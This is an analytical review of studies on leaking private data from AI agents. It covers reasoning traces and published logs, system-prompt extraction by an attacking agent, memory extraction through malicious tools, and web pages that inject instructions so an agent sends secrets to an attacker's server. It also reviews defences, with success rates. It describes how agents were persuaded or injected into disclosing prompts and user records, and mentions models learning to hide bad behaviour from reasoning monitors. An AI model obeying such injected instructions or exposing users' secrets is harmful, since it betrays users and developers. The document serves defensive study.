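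When users asked without giving the password, Gemini 2.5 Flash never revealed the password or the information it protected in its answers, but its reasoning summaries often contained the password. In one scenario, a user who had forgotten the password asked to hear a campfire story. In its reasoning summary, the model quoted the password and concluded that it couldn't share the story because the user didn't have the password. It then politely refused in its answer.

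The user in this example could copy the password from the summary and use it in the next message. A shop that put a staff discount code in its assistant's instructions and showed customers reasoning summaries could leak the code the same way. The finding concerns a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence of how often newer summaries leak, but it shows that shortening a trace does not reliably remove its secrets.

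### What people had published without knowing it

Panfilov and colleagues scanned 6,708 sessions published on GitHub and Hugging Face. A language model checked the 315,320 decoded blocks for private information and flagged 1,028 of them, from 328 sessions (4.9%).

The 704 private items from genuine users included 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys, 30 personal email addresses, 36 postal addresses and 130 names. Even one API key can let a stranger use paid services at the owner's expense.

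Only 64 of these items (9%) were in the encrypted blocks but not in the visible conversation. Anyone reading the published logs could already see the other 640. If the owners had later removed those from the visible text but left the blocks in place, the blocks would still have contained them.

Some of the wider totals include data about invented people. Test sessions in the collection raised the number of items from 704 to 912. The ClawBench benchmark, for example, gives the agent an invented customer with a passport number, a date of birth and a payment card, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned over these details while booking a flight. Such cases are good evidence that models copy personal data into their reasoning, but they harm nobody. The paper's headline figures of 367 personal details and 182 credentials include them. The 4.9% is also a share of all sessions, including tests, so it is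 not an estimate of how many real users' logs leak.

Labelling by a language model adds more uncertainty, because the model can mistake a dummy key from a tutorial for a real one or overlook a secret in an unusual format. To protect the owners, the researchers deleted the recovered secrets right after the automatic labelling and counting, so nobody can check the labels against them. The decoding models can also miscopy characters, and an API key with one wrong character counts as a leak even though a thief can't use it.

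The scan covered only sessions that people had chosen to publish. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more sensitive data, which seems likely, but they did not test any.

### Telling the model to leave private data out

The simplest remedy is a clearer instruction, but the evidence for it is mixed. The models that Green and colleagues tested had such an instruction and mostly did not follow it. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM*, an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning did not significantly reduce leaks that appeared only in the trace for any model.

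Das and colleagues report better results from a longer prompt that lists many kinds of personal data and forbids the model to repeat or think about them. They tested it on five open models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B, and it helped the most capable models most. The choice of test questions may explain part of the difference. Some of Das and colleagues' questions had nothing to do with the personal data in the context, so a model could answer them without mentioning it. Green and colleagues asked about the private field itself, which makes the data much harder to avoid mentioning.

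Qiao and colleagues tested three privacy instructions on their four models with reasoning turned on. The share of answers that leaked private data fell from 81.4% without an instruction to between 69.8% and 73.3% with one. Task completion was 97.9% without an instruction and between 94.2% and 99.0% with one. The leak rates cover only the answers, so the traces may have leaked as much as before.

### Replacing private data before the answer

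If the model doesn't leave private data out of its trace, software can remove the data before the model answers. Green and colleagues call their version RANA, for Reason, Anonymise, Answer. After the model finished its trace, they used GPT-4o-mini to find the personal values, replaced each one with a placeholder, and had the model write its answer from the edited trace.

In the table, utility is the share of appropriate fields that the model shared, and privacy is the share of answers that revealed nothing inappropriate:

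| Model | Utility before | Utility after | Answer privacy before | Answer privacy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 85% | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 85% | 70% | 89% | 92% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 82% | 67% | 88% | 92% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 76% | 64% | 92% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 80% | 78% | 87% | 87% |
| s1-32B | 77% | 67% | 86% | 86% |
| s1.1-32B | 86% | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 66% | 95% | 95% |

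With redaction, utility fell by about 8 points on average and answer privacy rose by about 3. That is a poor trade-off if the aim is safer answers. The main benefit should be in the trace, where an attacker would find placeholders instead of names and addresses. The table does not measure this benefit, which depends on how many values the detector misses.

The researchers believe that the placeholders made most models more cautious, so they withheld data they should have shared. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were less affected because they took personal details from the prompt and made little use of the trace. Even after the software cleans the trace, Maria's profile remains in the context, so an attacker who can extract the prompt can still get her data.

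Das and colleagues object that the redacting model has to read the raw trace, which creates another place where the data can leak. A company could reduce this risk by running the detector on its own computers, but it would still need to make sure that no log kept the original trace.

### Steering the model away from leaks

Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, tried to prevent leaks by changing the model's internal state just before it starts to reason. The state is a long list of numbers that the model computes for each token at each of its layers. The researchers recorded it for questions that had led to a leak and for questions that had not, and took the difference between the two averages:

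direction = (average state with a leak − average state without a leak) ÷ length of that difference

new state = old state + λ × direction

The number λ sets the strength of the change. The direction points towards leaking, so a negative λ moves the model away from leaking. The researchers applied the change only at the last token of the prompt, in the model's last layer, so they did not have to retrain the model. They used 15% of the AirGapAgent-R questions to find the direction, another 15% to choose the strength, and the remaining 2,912 for testing.

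| Model | Traces with a leak, before | Traces with a leak, after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The paper reports that leakage fell by 18%, 18% and 31% relative to each model's starting rate, or by 13.2, 6.9 and 2.4 percentage points. QwQ-32B still leaked in well over half of its traces. The smallest model had the largest relative improvement, but its utility score of about 11% suggests that it could barely do the task.

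Utility rose slightly for two of the models but fell by 6.3% for Llama, which exceeds the paper's stated loss of less than 5%. QwQ's result is more encouraging because it leaked less without losing utility.

It is unclear how well SALT would work elsewhere, because the direction came from the same set of invented profiles as the test questions and may partly reflect how those questions are written. Applying the method also requires access to the model's internal state, which ordinary customers of a commercial API don't have.

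### Training models to reason more discreetly

Das and colleagues wrote a training set of 350 medical and financial questions, each with an answer and an example of the reasoning trace they wanted. These traces refer to sensitive details in general terms or leave them out. In one example, a user asks for a patient's home address and insurance number. The trace includes a note that both are protected and that the model should refuse, but it doesn't include either detail.

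They fine-tuned the same five open models on this set and report that training substantially reduced the exposure of personal data with little loss of utility, and that weaker models needed it most because prompts alone did not help them enough. The set is small and language models helped generate it, so tests with real records and with attackers who try to get around the training would provide stronger evidence.

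Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, argued that private data ends up in traces because models don't follow instructions while they reason. They therefore trained models on up to 3,000 examples with instructions unrelated to privacy, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. They expected that models that learned to follow instructions about their reasoning would also follow instructions about private data.

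Training on the trace alone made Qwen3 8B worse at following instructions in its answer. On a general test of instruction following, the share of instructions it followed rose from 39% to 76% in its trace but fell from 87% to 47% in its answer. The researchers solved this by using two sets of small add-on weights, one for the trace and one for the answer, and switching between them when the model finished reasoning. The model then followed 76% of instructions in its trace and 86% in its answer.

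The privacy tests covered six models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, using PasswordEval and PEEP, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The privacy score, which is one minus the leak rate, rose by an average of 21.7 points on PasswordEval and 22.7 on PEEP. The largest gain was 51.9 points, for Qwen3 14B on PasswordEval. These gains are much larger than SALT's, although the tests are different.

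The gains sometimes made the models worse at their tasks, which the researchers attribute to a trade-off between reasoning well and following instructions about how to reason. They detected leaks by searching for the exact secret, which works well for passwords but misses a reworded medical condition. The search would also miss translated secrets. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM*, most models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records.

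Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to avoid sensitive conclusions. On a separate set of 500 tasks, the training lowered the leak rate of the model's answers from 78.4% to 64.8%, while task completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%. They ran this test with reasoning off, so it is not evidence that the training would also reduce leaks in reasoning traces.

Training on traces may make safety research harder. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier work in which models penalised for what they wrote in their reasoning learned to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Their own method rewrites example traces instead of penalising the model for its thoughts, so it may avoid this problem, but they did not design their privacy tests to check this.

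### Filtering the text afterwards

A filter removes private data from a model's output without changing the model. Ahrend and colleagues compared several filters on output from six models, including o3, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-R1. They gave each model an invented personal detail of one of 11 types, then asked for it, once directly and once with a request to reason step by step. On average, the detail appeared in 52.3% of the direct responses and 86.3% of the step-by-step ones.

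The prompt in this test asked the models to write their reasoning as a list of steps in their answers, so the text was not a hidden trace. The direct request asked the model to list relevant details, while the step-by-step request told it to recall what the user had said earlier. Some of the increase may therefore come from a clearer request.

The filters ranged from simple patterns, such as 12 to 19 digits for a payment card, to large language models acting as judges. GLiNER2 is a small model that recognises names, addresses and similar items in text. The risk-weighted F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many leaks a filter catches with how often its alarms are correct. In this score, a payment card or social security number counts nine times as much as a name.

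| Filter | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted F1 | Sensitive tokens left, as a share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 41% | 0.63 | 2.5% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 32% | 0.31 | 1.2% |
| GLiNER2 | 56% | 0.84 | 0.1% |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.68 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.74 | 0.2% |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks, but GLiNER2 was better at catching the most dangerous ones. The best filter also depended on which model wrote the text. Opus scored 0.998 on Llama's output but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's. The highest score any filter achieved on DeepSeek-R1's output was 0.637, by the simple patterns. The researchers suspect that the model's long reasoning puts personal data into forms that filters do not recognise.

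These scores measure detection, not how much useful text the filters removed along with the private data. A filter that edits only the displayed trace should leave the answer unchanged, but one that blocks whole responses could stop Maria's assistant from giving her own address to a delivery company. The researchers did not test attackers who disguise the data, for instance by spelling out a card number in words, and they think their results underestimate the worst case.

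### Deleting reasoning blocks before sharing a log

Panfilov and colleagues advise people who publish agent sessions to delete every reasoning block if the agent had access to any private information, since publishers cannot redact a block they cannot read.

Deleting the reasoning blocks removes all the private data in them, including the 64 items that were not visible elsewhere in the genuine users' logs. The other 640 would still have been readable in the conversation, so the owner also has to clean the visible text. Ordinary software is safer for this than the agent, which may restate the secrets in a new reasoning block. If an agent does the cleaning, the owner should delete the blocks afterwards.

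Deleting the reasoning from a published log doesn't affect the finished task, but anyone who continues the session must do so without the model's earlier reasoning. Researchers who publish long runs for others to resume lose the most. For everyone else, deletion has little downside. It remains worthwhile even though the providers had blocked the original replay attack by August 2026, because copies of a published log can stay online for years and, as the later compaction flaw showed, a fix for one route can leave another open.

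## Can attackers also extract system prompts, memory and other context?

Researchers have made agents reveal much of their context besides reasoning, including the developer's system prompt, records of earlier requests, and secrets such as API keys. Much of this text exists before the task begins, so researchers can place a prompt or record of their own in the context and check the extracted text against it. The system prompt also stays the same across runs, unlike a reasoning trace, so an attacker can ask for it in several ways and compare the answers.

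Leaked context often harms someone other than the model's provider. A system prompt usually belongs to the developer who built the agent, and a memory record may belong to another user. The system prompt may also describe exceptions to the agent's safety rules that an attacker can exploit.

### An agent that questions other models

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the task of extracting other models' system prompts. The researchers wrote a fixed list of 28 approaches in advance. Half use a single message, and the other half spread the request over a conversation. Some ask for the prompt in an unusual format that the model's training may not cover, while others use persuasion, such as a claim of authority. The agent, called JustAsk, picks an approach from the list, writes the questions itself and learns from the result.

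To decide what to try next, JustAsk gives each approach a score:

score = success rate so far + √2 × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the total number of attempts so far, and n is the number that used this approach. The second term raises the scores of approaches the agent has rarely tried. Suppose one approach has worked in three of five attempts and another has failed in its only attempt. Their scores are about 1.45 and 1.89, so the agent tries the second approach again.

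In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 models through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API. They allowed up to 20 attempts per model, and by their criterion JustAsk succeeded on all 41. For 33 of the models, a single request to reflect on their own guidelines was enough. The other eight, including GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took a longer conversation. Closed models needed 4.8 turns on average, compared with 2.4 for open-weight models.

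### Did the models reveal a real prompt?

JustAsk had no access to the real prompts, so it measured success by how closely a model's answers agreed with each other. It turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. It then averaged the similarity between repeated uses of one approach and the similarity between different approaches, and counted an average of at least 0.7 as success. The success rate falls from 100% at that threshold to 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

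Agreement between answers is weak evidence that a model copied them from a system prompt, because it can describe its trained behaviour consistently without reading one. In a worked example in the paper, two answers score 0.891, although both say little more than that the model is helpful and honest and declines harmful requests. Many assistants would describe themselves this way. A model that a customer calls through an API may have no system prompt unless the customer supplies one.

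The researchers graded 68% of the extractions as containing only a basic identity and general guidelines, and 29% as containing detailed rules. Only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave the actual wording. Eleven models named the wrong developer, an error unlikely to appear in a genuine system prompt.

Systems with public prompts provide better evidence. JustAsk's text scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI has published for Grok. It scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding assistants whose prompts are available because their code is open source. These scores measure similarity of meaning, not the share of words recovered.

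Choosing approaches adaptively helped only in some tests. With three attempts at a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, an older fixed collection of attack prompts called Raccoon scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3, and JustAsk scored 0.752. JustAsk did better on only one of the four models in that test, GPT-4o, by 0.727 to 0.701. JustAsk gained more from extra attempts than an agent without the list. Between three and ten attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, its score rose from 0.756 to 0.889, while the other agent's stayed at about 0.80.

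Qu and colleagues used the EchoCoT attack on o4-mini and got text matching a publicly reported system prompt, but not the model's reasoning. This suggests that a model can protect one part of its context and still reveal another. A match with an outside source is more convincing than agreement between a model's own answers. However, this is a single observation with no success rate, and a publicly reported prompt is less certain than one OpenAI has confirmed.

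An attacker may not need the exact wording of a system prompt. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) tests whether an extracted prompt works like the original by asking the same ten questions under each prompt and comparing the responses. The paper also considers a website owner who uses an agent's extracted prompt to design pages that stop the agent from completing its user's task.

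### Telling a model to keep its prompt secret

Zheng and colleagues tested two defences on four models with known system prompts. The simple defence was one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The detailed defence was about 2,500 characters long, described the approaches on JustAsk's list and gave the model a standard refusal. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the real prompt:

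| Model | No defence | Simple defence | Detailed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple defence lowered the average score by 6.0% and the detailed one by 18.4%. It is hard to tell how much of the prompt still leaked, because the researchers based each test prompt on the same model's descriptions of itself from the earlier experiment. A model could therefore score well by describing its usual behaviour, even if it revealed nothing from the test prompt. Running the attack without the test prompt would measure this effect, but Zheng and colleagues do not report doing so.

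### A deployed product: Claude Code

Zheng and colleagues also extracted system prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 at the time of their January 2026 paper. Its main agent hands parts of a job to subagents, each with its own system prompt. The main agent disclosed its prompt when the researchers asked. The subagents refused at first, but the main agent persuaded them to disclose theirs after the researchers told it to use an extraction strategy.

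The five prompts total 6,973 tokens, according to the paper's detailed results. The introduction gives that figure as the length of the main agent's prompt alone, which the detailed results put at 1,707 tokens. The extracted prompt for the subagent that explores files scored 0.94 against a version that other developers had recovered from Claude Code's software package.

Zheng and colleagues report no fix. Training the model to refuse extraction requests would do little to protect the prompts here, because anyone who installs the package can recover them from it. Extraction matters more when a developer keeps the prompts on a server. The researchers advise developers to treat system prompts as public and to limit what each agent can do. They cite the example of Claude Code's file explorer, which is allowed to read files but not change them.

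### How past users' records come back

Some agents store earlier requests and use them as examples for new tasks. The software compares each new request with the stored ones and adds the most similar records to the context. If all users share one memory, an attacker can retrieve other people's records with a similar request and tell the agent to output them.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested memory extraction on two agents that ran on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, and RAP shops online. Each had 200 requests in its memory. With 30 attack prompts, the researchers extracted 50 different requests from EHRAgent (25% of its memory) and 26 from RAP (13%).

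The attack had to suit the way each agent works. RAP acts on a shopping website and doesn't write replies, so the researchers made it enter the records in the search box. When the attack prompts did not specify where the records should go, the number extracted fell from 26 to 6 for RAP and from 50 to 36 for EHRAgent.

Retrieval set the upper limit. The 30 prompts brought only 55 different records into EHRAgent's context and 27 into RAP's, and the agents revealed nearly all of them. The researchers then varied the memory, the model and the attack:

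| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Comparing requests by spelling instead of meaning | 50 records extracted instead of 20 from EHRAgent, 46 instead of 26 from RAP |
| Retrieving more records per request | More records extracted from both agents |
| Enlarging the memory from 50 to 500 records | 59 records extracted instead of 31 from EHRAgent |
| Sending more attack prompts | The number kept rising up to 50 prompts, the most they tested |
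| Attacker knows that RAP compares by meaning | 50 prompts retrieved 84 records instead of 35, though RAP did not reveal all of them |
| Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3 70B in RAP | 17 records extracted instead of 26 |

The larger memory leaked more records but a smaller share of its total, 12% compared with 62%. Llama completed only 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o, so its lower number is not a sign of better protection.

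Keeping a separate memory for each user would block this attack, because the attacker's requests would retrieve only the attacker's own records.

### Reaching a separate memory through a tool

A separate memory can still leak if the user's own agent sends out its records. Suppose Maria's assistant uses a weather service that an attacker runs. The attacker can't search her memory directly, but her assistant reads whatever the service returns and may include details from her memory in its next call to the service.

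In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an attack called SPORE for this situation. The tool's first result tells the agent to keep calling the tool and to pass along what is in the agent's context. Later results contain only a topic, such as health or finance. The agent's software uses each tool result to search the memory, so the topic determines which of Maria's records enter the context. The agent then sends those records to the tool as arguments.

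Sending the instruction only once makes the searches more effective. The software compares the whole tool result with the stored records, so repeating a long instruction every time would make the searches resemble each other and return many of the same records.

Gao and colleagues tested SPORE on an agent with 200 medical records in its memory and 200 user requests that called the malicious tool. SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records when the agent ran on GPT-5-mini, 75.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% on DeepSeek-chat. The best older attack, which the researchers adapted to work through a tool, extracted 30.0%, 17.5% and 32.5% respectively. Elsewhere, the paper reports that all the older attacks extracted less than 10% on GPT-5-mini under what appear to be the same settings, so the size of SPORE's advantage is uncertain.

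As in the earlier study, retrieving more records per search increased the leak. SPORE's rate rose from about 60% with two records to 90.5% with six. A memory system that controls retrieval and summarises records lowered the rate to 55.0%.

Few users would call the same malicious tool 200 times. SPORE therefore plants an instruction in the conversation or long-term memory that makes the agent call the tool again during unrelated requests. With this addition, the attack extracted 47.0% of the records after the user had triggered the tool 20 times.

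A user might notice that something was wrong, because the GPT-5-mini agent properly answered only 61.5% of requests during the main test. The researchers also used their own agent software, so their rates may not apply to commercial assistants. But *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial agents, shows that Google's Gemini leaked information to a third party when it had access to tools and memory. The audit also found that agents store more than they show users, which makes it hard for users to know what could leak.

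### A web page that makes the agent send data

If an agent opens web pages, an outsider can attack it without running a tool. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of a link, including the page's title and description, and add it to the context. If Tom emailed Maria a link, her assistant might read instructions in the preview without her ever seeing them.

In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues tested this on an agent running on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. They placed a secret in the agent's context and asked it to summarise a page. Instructions on the page told the agent to send the secret to the attacker's server in a web request.

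The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page, with and without redirects, and told the agent to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them (88.1%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the visible answer looked normal, so a safety check of the answers alone would have missed them.

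The conditions favoured the attacker because the system prompt explained little besides the tool format and the secret was in plain view. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only one model. Their result shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would work on a current commercial assistant.

Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 77% of runs, compared with 99% when it sent the secret whole. Lan and colleagues argue that splitting also makes a leak harder to detect, since the first request contained sensitive data in only 26.3% of the split runs. But they report 15.8% for the first three requests combined, which is impossible by their own definition because those three include the first. Their data therefore can't show how much splitting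 helps an attacker avoid detection.

### Which controls stopped the requests?

The researchers then tested controls on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Control | Agent tried to send a request | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt warning against instructions in web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
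| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All controls together | 0% | 0% |

The warning and the tags work only if the model follows them. Adding tags to the warning prevented three more requests in 30 runs than the warning alone, a difference that could be chance.

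The list of allowed domains has the strongest evidence behind it. The agent tried to contact the attacker in every run, and the software blocked every request, regardless of the model's output. An attacker could still route data through an allowed website, such as one that redirects visitors elsewhere. The list also limits what the agent can do, since an assistant that can contact only a few approved sites is of little use to Maria for comparing restaurants.

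The evidence for the other network controls is weaker. The block on suspicious addresses looked for words such as "collect", which appeared in the researchers' own attack address, so a different address might have got through. The two filters inspect outgoing requests, so they should not change how often the agent tries to send one. Yet attempts fell to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other, which checks for random-looking strings. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when this second filter is active, but they don't explain how the model would know that it is. Because the agent made no attempts with this filter on, the test cannot show whether the filter works.

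Lan and colleagues also propose labelling all text from web pages as untrusted and tracking which tool calls it influences. The software could then block those calls or ask the user for approval. They did not test this.

### Access, verification and success compared

| Target | What the attacker needs | How to check the extracted text | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A conversation with the model | Repeat the extraction, or compare it with a public prompt | Consistent answers from 41 of 41 models, actual wording from one |
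| Memory that users share | The ability to send the agent requests | Compare it with the stored records, which only the researchers have | 25% and 13% of 200 records with 30 prompts |
| Separate memory for each user | A tool that the victim's agent calls | The same | 80.0% of 200 records with 200 user requests, 47.0% with 20 |
| Runtime context | A web page that the victim's agent previews | Inspect the requests that reach the server | A request in 88.1% of 480 runs on one small model |

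These percentages count different things (models, records and runs), so they do not show which target is easiest to extract. The access each attack requires is easier to compare. Anyone who can talk to an agent can try to get its system prompt, and a developer can limit the damage by keeping passwords and keys out of the prompt. Users have fewer ways to protect themselves from a malicious tool or web page, because an assistant like Maria's needs her private data to do its job.

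Attackers also differ from researchers in what they can verify. They can test a stolen API key immediately, but they usually have no original to compare with an extracted medical record. Even if the record is inaccurate, it can still harm the person it names.

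## Which defences stop a model from repeating its reasoning?

A list of allowed domains can stop Maria's assistant from sending a secret to a stranger's server, whatever the model writes. Providers can't put a similar barrier between a model and an API customer, because the customer is paying for the model's output. To hide reasoning from customers, a provider has to stop the model from copying it into the output, block any copy before it reaches them, or leave the model no reasoning to copy.

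Qu and colleagues tested several of these defences against EchoCoT, their attack in which a scratchpad tool rejects the model's notes. They used 100 questions from their main test set and counted near-verbatim copies (ASR@90) on the same three open-weight models. They also tested two of the defences against an adaptive attacker, who searches for new rejection messages once the defence is in place.

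| Defence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 24% | 48% | 46.0% |
| Defensive system prompt | 15% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Defensive system prompt, adaptive attacker | 29% | 0% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning-token count hidden | 25% | 2% | 17% | 14.7% |
| Reasoning-token count hidden, adaptive attacker | 49% | 5% | 37% | 30.3% |
| All token counts hidden | 23% to 29% | 0% to 1% | 13% to 16% | 12.0% to 15.0% |
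| Reasoning-token count wrong by up to 10% | 31% | 1% | 19% | 17.0% |
| Reasoning-token count wrong by 20% to 30% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 13.0% |
| Reasoning deleted after the first tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 100 questions per model, chance can shift a measured rate near 30% by about nine points either way. A measured rate of zero could still reflect a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Telling the model not to

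The defensive system prompt told the models to treat tool results as untrusted and not to reveal, reproduce or archive their hidden reasoning for users or external tools. It stopped Qwen and GLM from producing near-verbatim copies, even after the attacker searched again. On DeepSeek, the second search raised the success rate from 15% to 29%. At that rate, a customer who asked 10,000 questions would get about 2,900 near-verbatim traces.

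The zeros also depend on how hard the attacker searched. In the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the rejection messages, changing one feature at a time. It went through the 540 practice questions at most once and stopped after ten batches without improvement. If the second search had the same limits, an attacker with more time or a stronger model might get past the prompt on Qwen and GLM too.

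API customers normally write the system prompt, and a customer who wanted to extract the reasoning would leave this warning out. The defence therefore works against customers only if the provider adds its own instructions above theirs. Providers can do this, and the text that EchoCoT extracted from o4-mini appears to be an example. The developer of Maria's assistant can use the same kind of prompt against outsiders without the provider's help.

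A system prompt did much less against Reasoning Exposure Prompting (REP), the attack with worked examples. The main tests by Lu and colleagues already included a system prompt that instructed the model to keep its reasoning in the trace. They then tried two more prompt-level defences. One came from work by Agarwal and colleagues (2024) on preventing system-prompt leaks. The other came from Alon and Kamfonas (2023), who detect attacks by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. High perplexity can reveal an attack that contains near-random strings, but REP's examples consist of ordinary questions, reasoning and code.

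The table also includes a training defence. "Similarity" is the ROUGE-L score between the trace under attack (r1) and the exposed text (r2), and "same answer" is the share of final answers that matched the model's normal answers.

| Defence against REP | Similarity, Qwen3-14B | Similarity, Qwen3-32B | Same answer, 14B | Same answer, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | 0.482 | 0.640 | 33.8% | 33.1% |
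| Defence adapted from prompt-leak prevention | 0.539 | 0.489 | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| Defence adapted from perplexity detection | 0.477 | 0.634 | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| SecAlign-style training | 0.154 | 0.160 | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The perplexity defence had almost no effect. The defence against prompt leaks lowered the similarity on the larger model but raised it on the smaller one, so it had no consistent benefit.

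The prompt in the EchoCoT test may have worked better because it named the behaviour the attack relies on, which is archiving reasoning through a tool. The prompt in the REP test only prescribed a format, and REP gives the model examples in a different format. However, the two studies measured different things. Even without a defence, REP recovered no more than 5% of traces nearly verbatim for any model on any of Qu and colleagues' question sets, so any prompt would have looked effective against it in a test that counted only near-verbatim copies. Testing both prompts against both attacks would show which works better.

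Qu and colleagues report only how often the attack succeeded, so the prompt's effect on the agent's ordinary work is unknown. Tool results often contain legitimate directions, such as an instruction in an error message to send a date in another format. An agent that distrusted every tool result might ignore these directions.

### Training the model to resist

SecAlign, a method that Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues published in 2025, trains a model on pairs of responses to a prompt that contains an injected instruction. One response carries out the user's request and the other follows the injection, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the first. Lu and colleagues adapted this method and tested it against REP.

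The training had a much larger effect than the prompts. After it, Qwen3-14B almost stopped copying its trace. The similarity fell from 0.482 to 0.154, close to the 0.132 measured when the model is simply asked to repeat its reasoning, without examples.

The trained models still wrote reasoning in their visible output. The exposed text was only 8% shorter than before on Qwen3-14B and 37% longer on Qwen3-32B. Its similarity to the model's normal reasoning (r0) hardly fell on the smaller model and fell from 0.289 to 0.240 on the larger one. This may be because the models ignored their trace and worked through the problem again in the visible answer. Doing so would protect the exact wording of the trace, but an attacker who wants training data might not care about the difference.

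These scores cover only parseable outputs, whose share fell from 78.2% to 50.0% for Qwen3-14B and from 99.7% to 86.7% for Qwen3-32B. An unparseable output may still be unsafe, since a person could read any reasoning in it.

The drop in matching answers may mean that training made the model worse at solving problems. But the researchers measured the drop under attack, so the trained model may only have reacted differently to REP's unusual prompts. The paper does not report accuracy on ordinary questions before and after training, which would distinguish between these explanations.

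The figures for Qwen3-32B need extra caution because the paper reports different results for what seems to be the same attack on that model. The attack produced parseable output 61.0% of the time and matching answers 24.4% of the time in the comparison of six models, but 99.7% and 33.1% in the defence test. The similarity is 0.640 in both. Lu and colleagues describe all the defences they tested as stand-ins for those of a real service.

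They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the training. REP is a family of formats, and they argue that a defence against one format may fail against a slightly different one. They recommend testing defences against changing formats combined with jailbreaks that suppress refusals.

### Teaching refusals

A provider can also train a model to refuse requests for its reasoning. The three open-weight models in the EchoCoT study seem to have had little such training, since none of their incomplete copies was a refusal.

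OpenAI's o4-mini recognised the attack and refused in one output, but another output shows the weakness of refusal training. In that output, the model's reasoning first favoured refusal, then used a claim of authority in the injected text to justify partly complying. Two selected outputs are not enough to estimate how often each result occurs. Qu and colleagues add that even failed attempts can reveal the model's policies and how it phrases its reasoning, which could help an attacker write the next injection.

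Refusal training has to cover every model that can read the reasoning. Before the August 2026 fixes, Panfilov and colleagues bypassed the refusals of strong Claude models by having Claude Haiku 4.5 read out their encrypted blocks. They propose training models specifically to refuse to transcribe hidden reasoning, but did not test this. Qu and colleagues also leave safety training to future work, so refusal training has not been tested against either attack.

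### Keeping instructions apart from data

Instruction isolation means trying to separate trusted instructions from the data in a model's context, either by training the model or through the design of the software around it.

In the training approach, which SecAlign uses, the application marks which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and the model learns to follow commands only in the user's part. In 2026, Lan and colleagues put tags around untrusted web text and found that such labels do little if the model has not learned to use them.

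Isolation by design does not rely on the model to follow its instructions. One version splits the assistant into two models. The first plans which tools to use based on Maria's request, but never reads the emails. The second reads Tom's email, but can only fill in a form, for instance with the day and time he asks for. The software then passes these values directly to the calendar tool.

This would also protect the reasoning. The planner's trace may mention Maria's medical appointment, but Tom can only address the second model, whose trace contains little beyond his own email. However, the planner can't read the email, so it can't change its plan when Tom asks for something unexpected.

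The published tests of isolation measured different kinds of leak:

- Lan and colleagues measured whether a planted secret left the agent, not whether the agent revealed its reasoning.
- The SecAlign-style test measured the exposure of reasoning, but only under REP, where the whole attack arrives in the user's own message.
- The defensive prompt against EchoCoT, which told the model to distrust tool results, is the closest thing to a test of isolation against reasoning extraction through a tool.

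None of these tests measured whether a split design like the one above protects reasoning.

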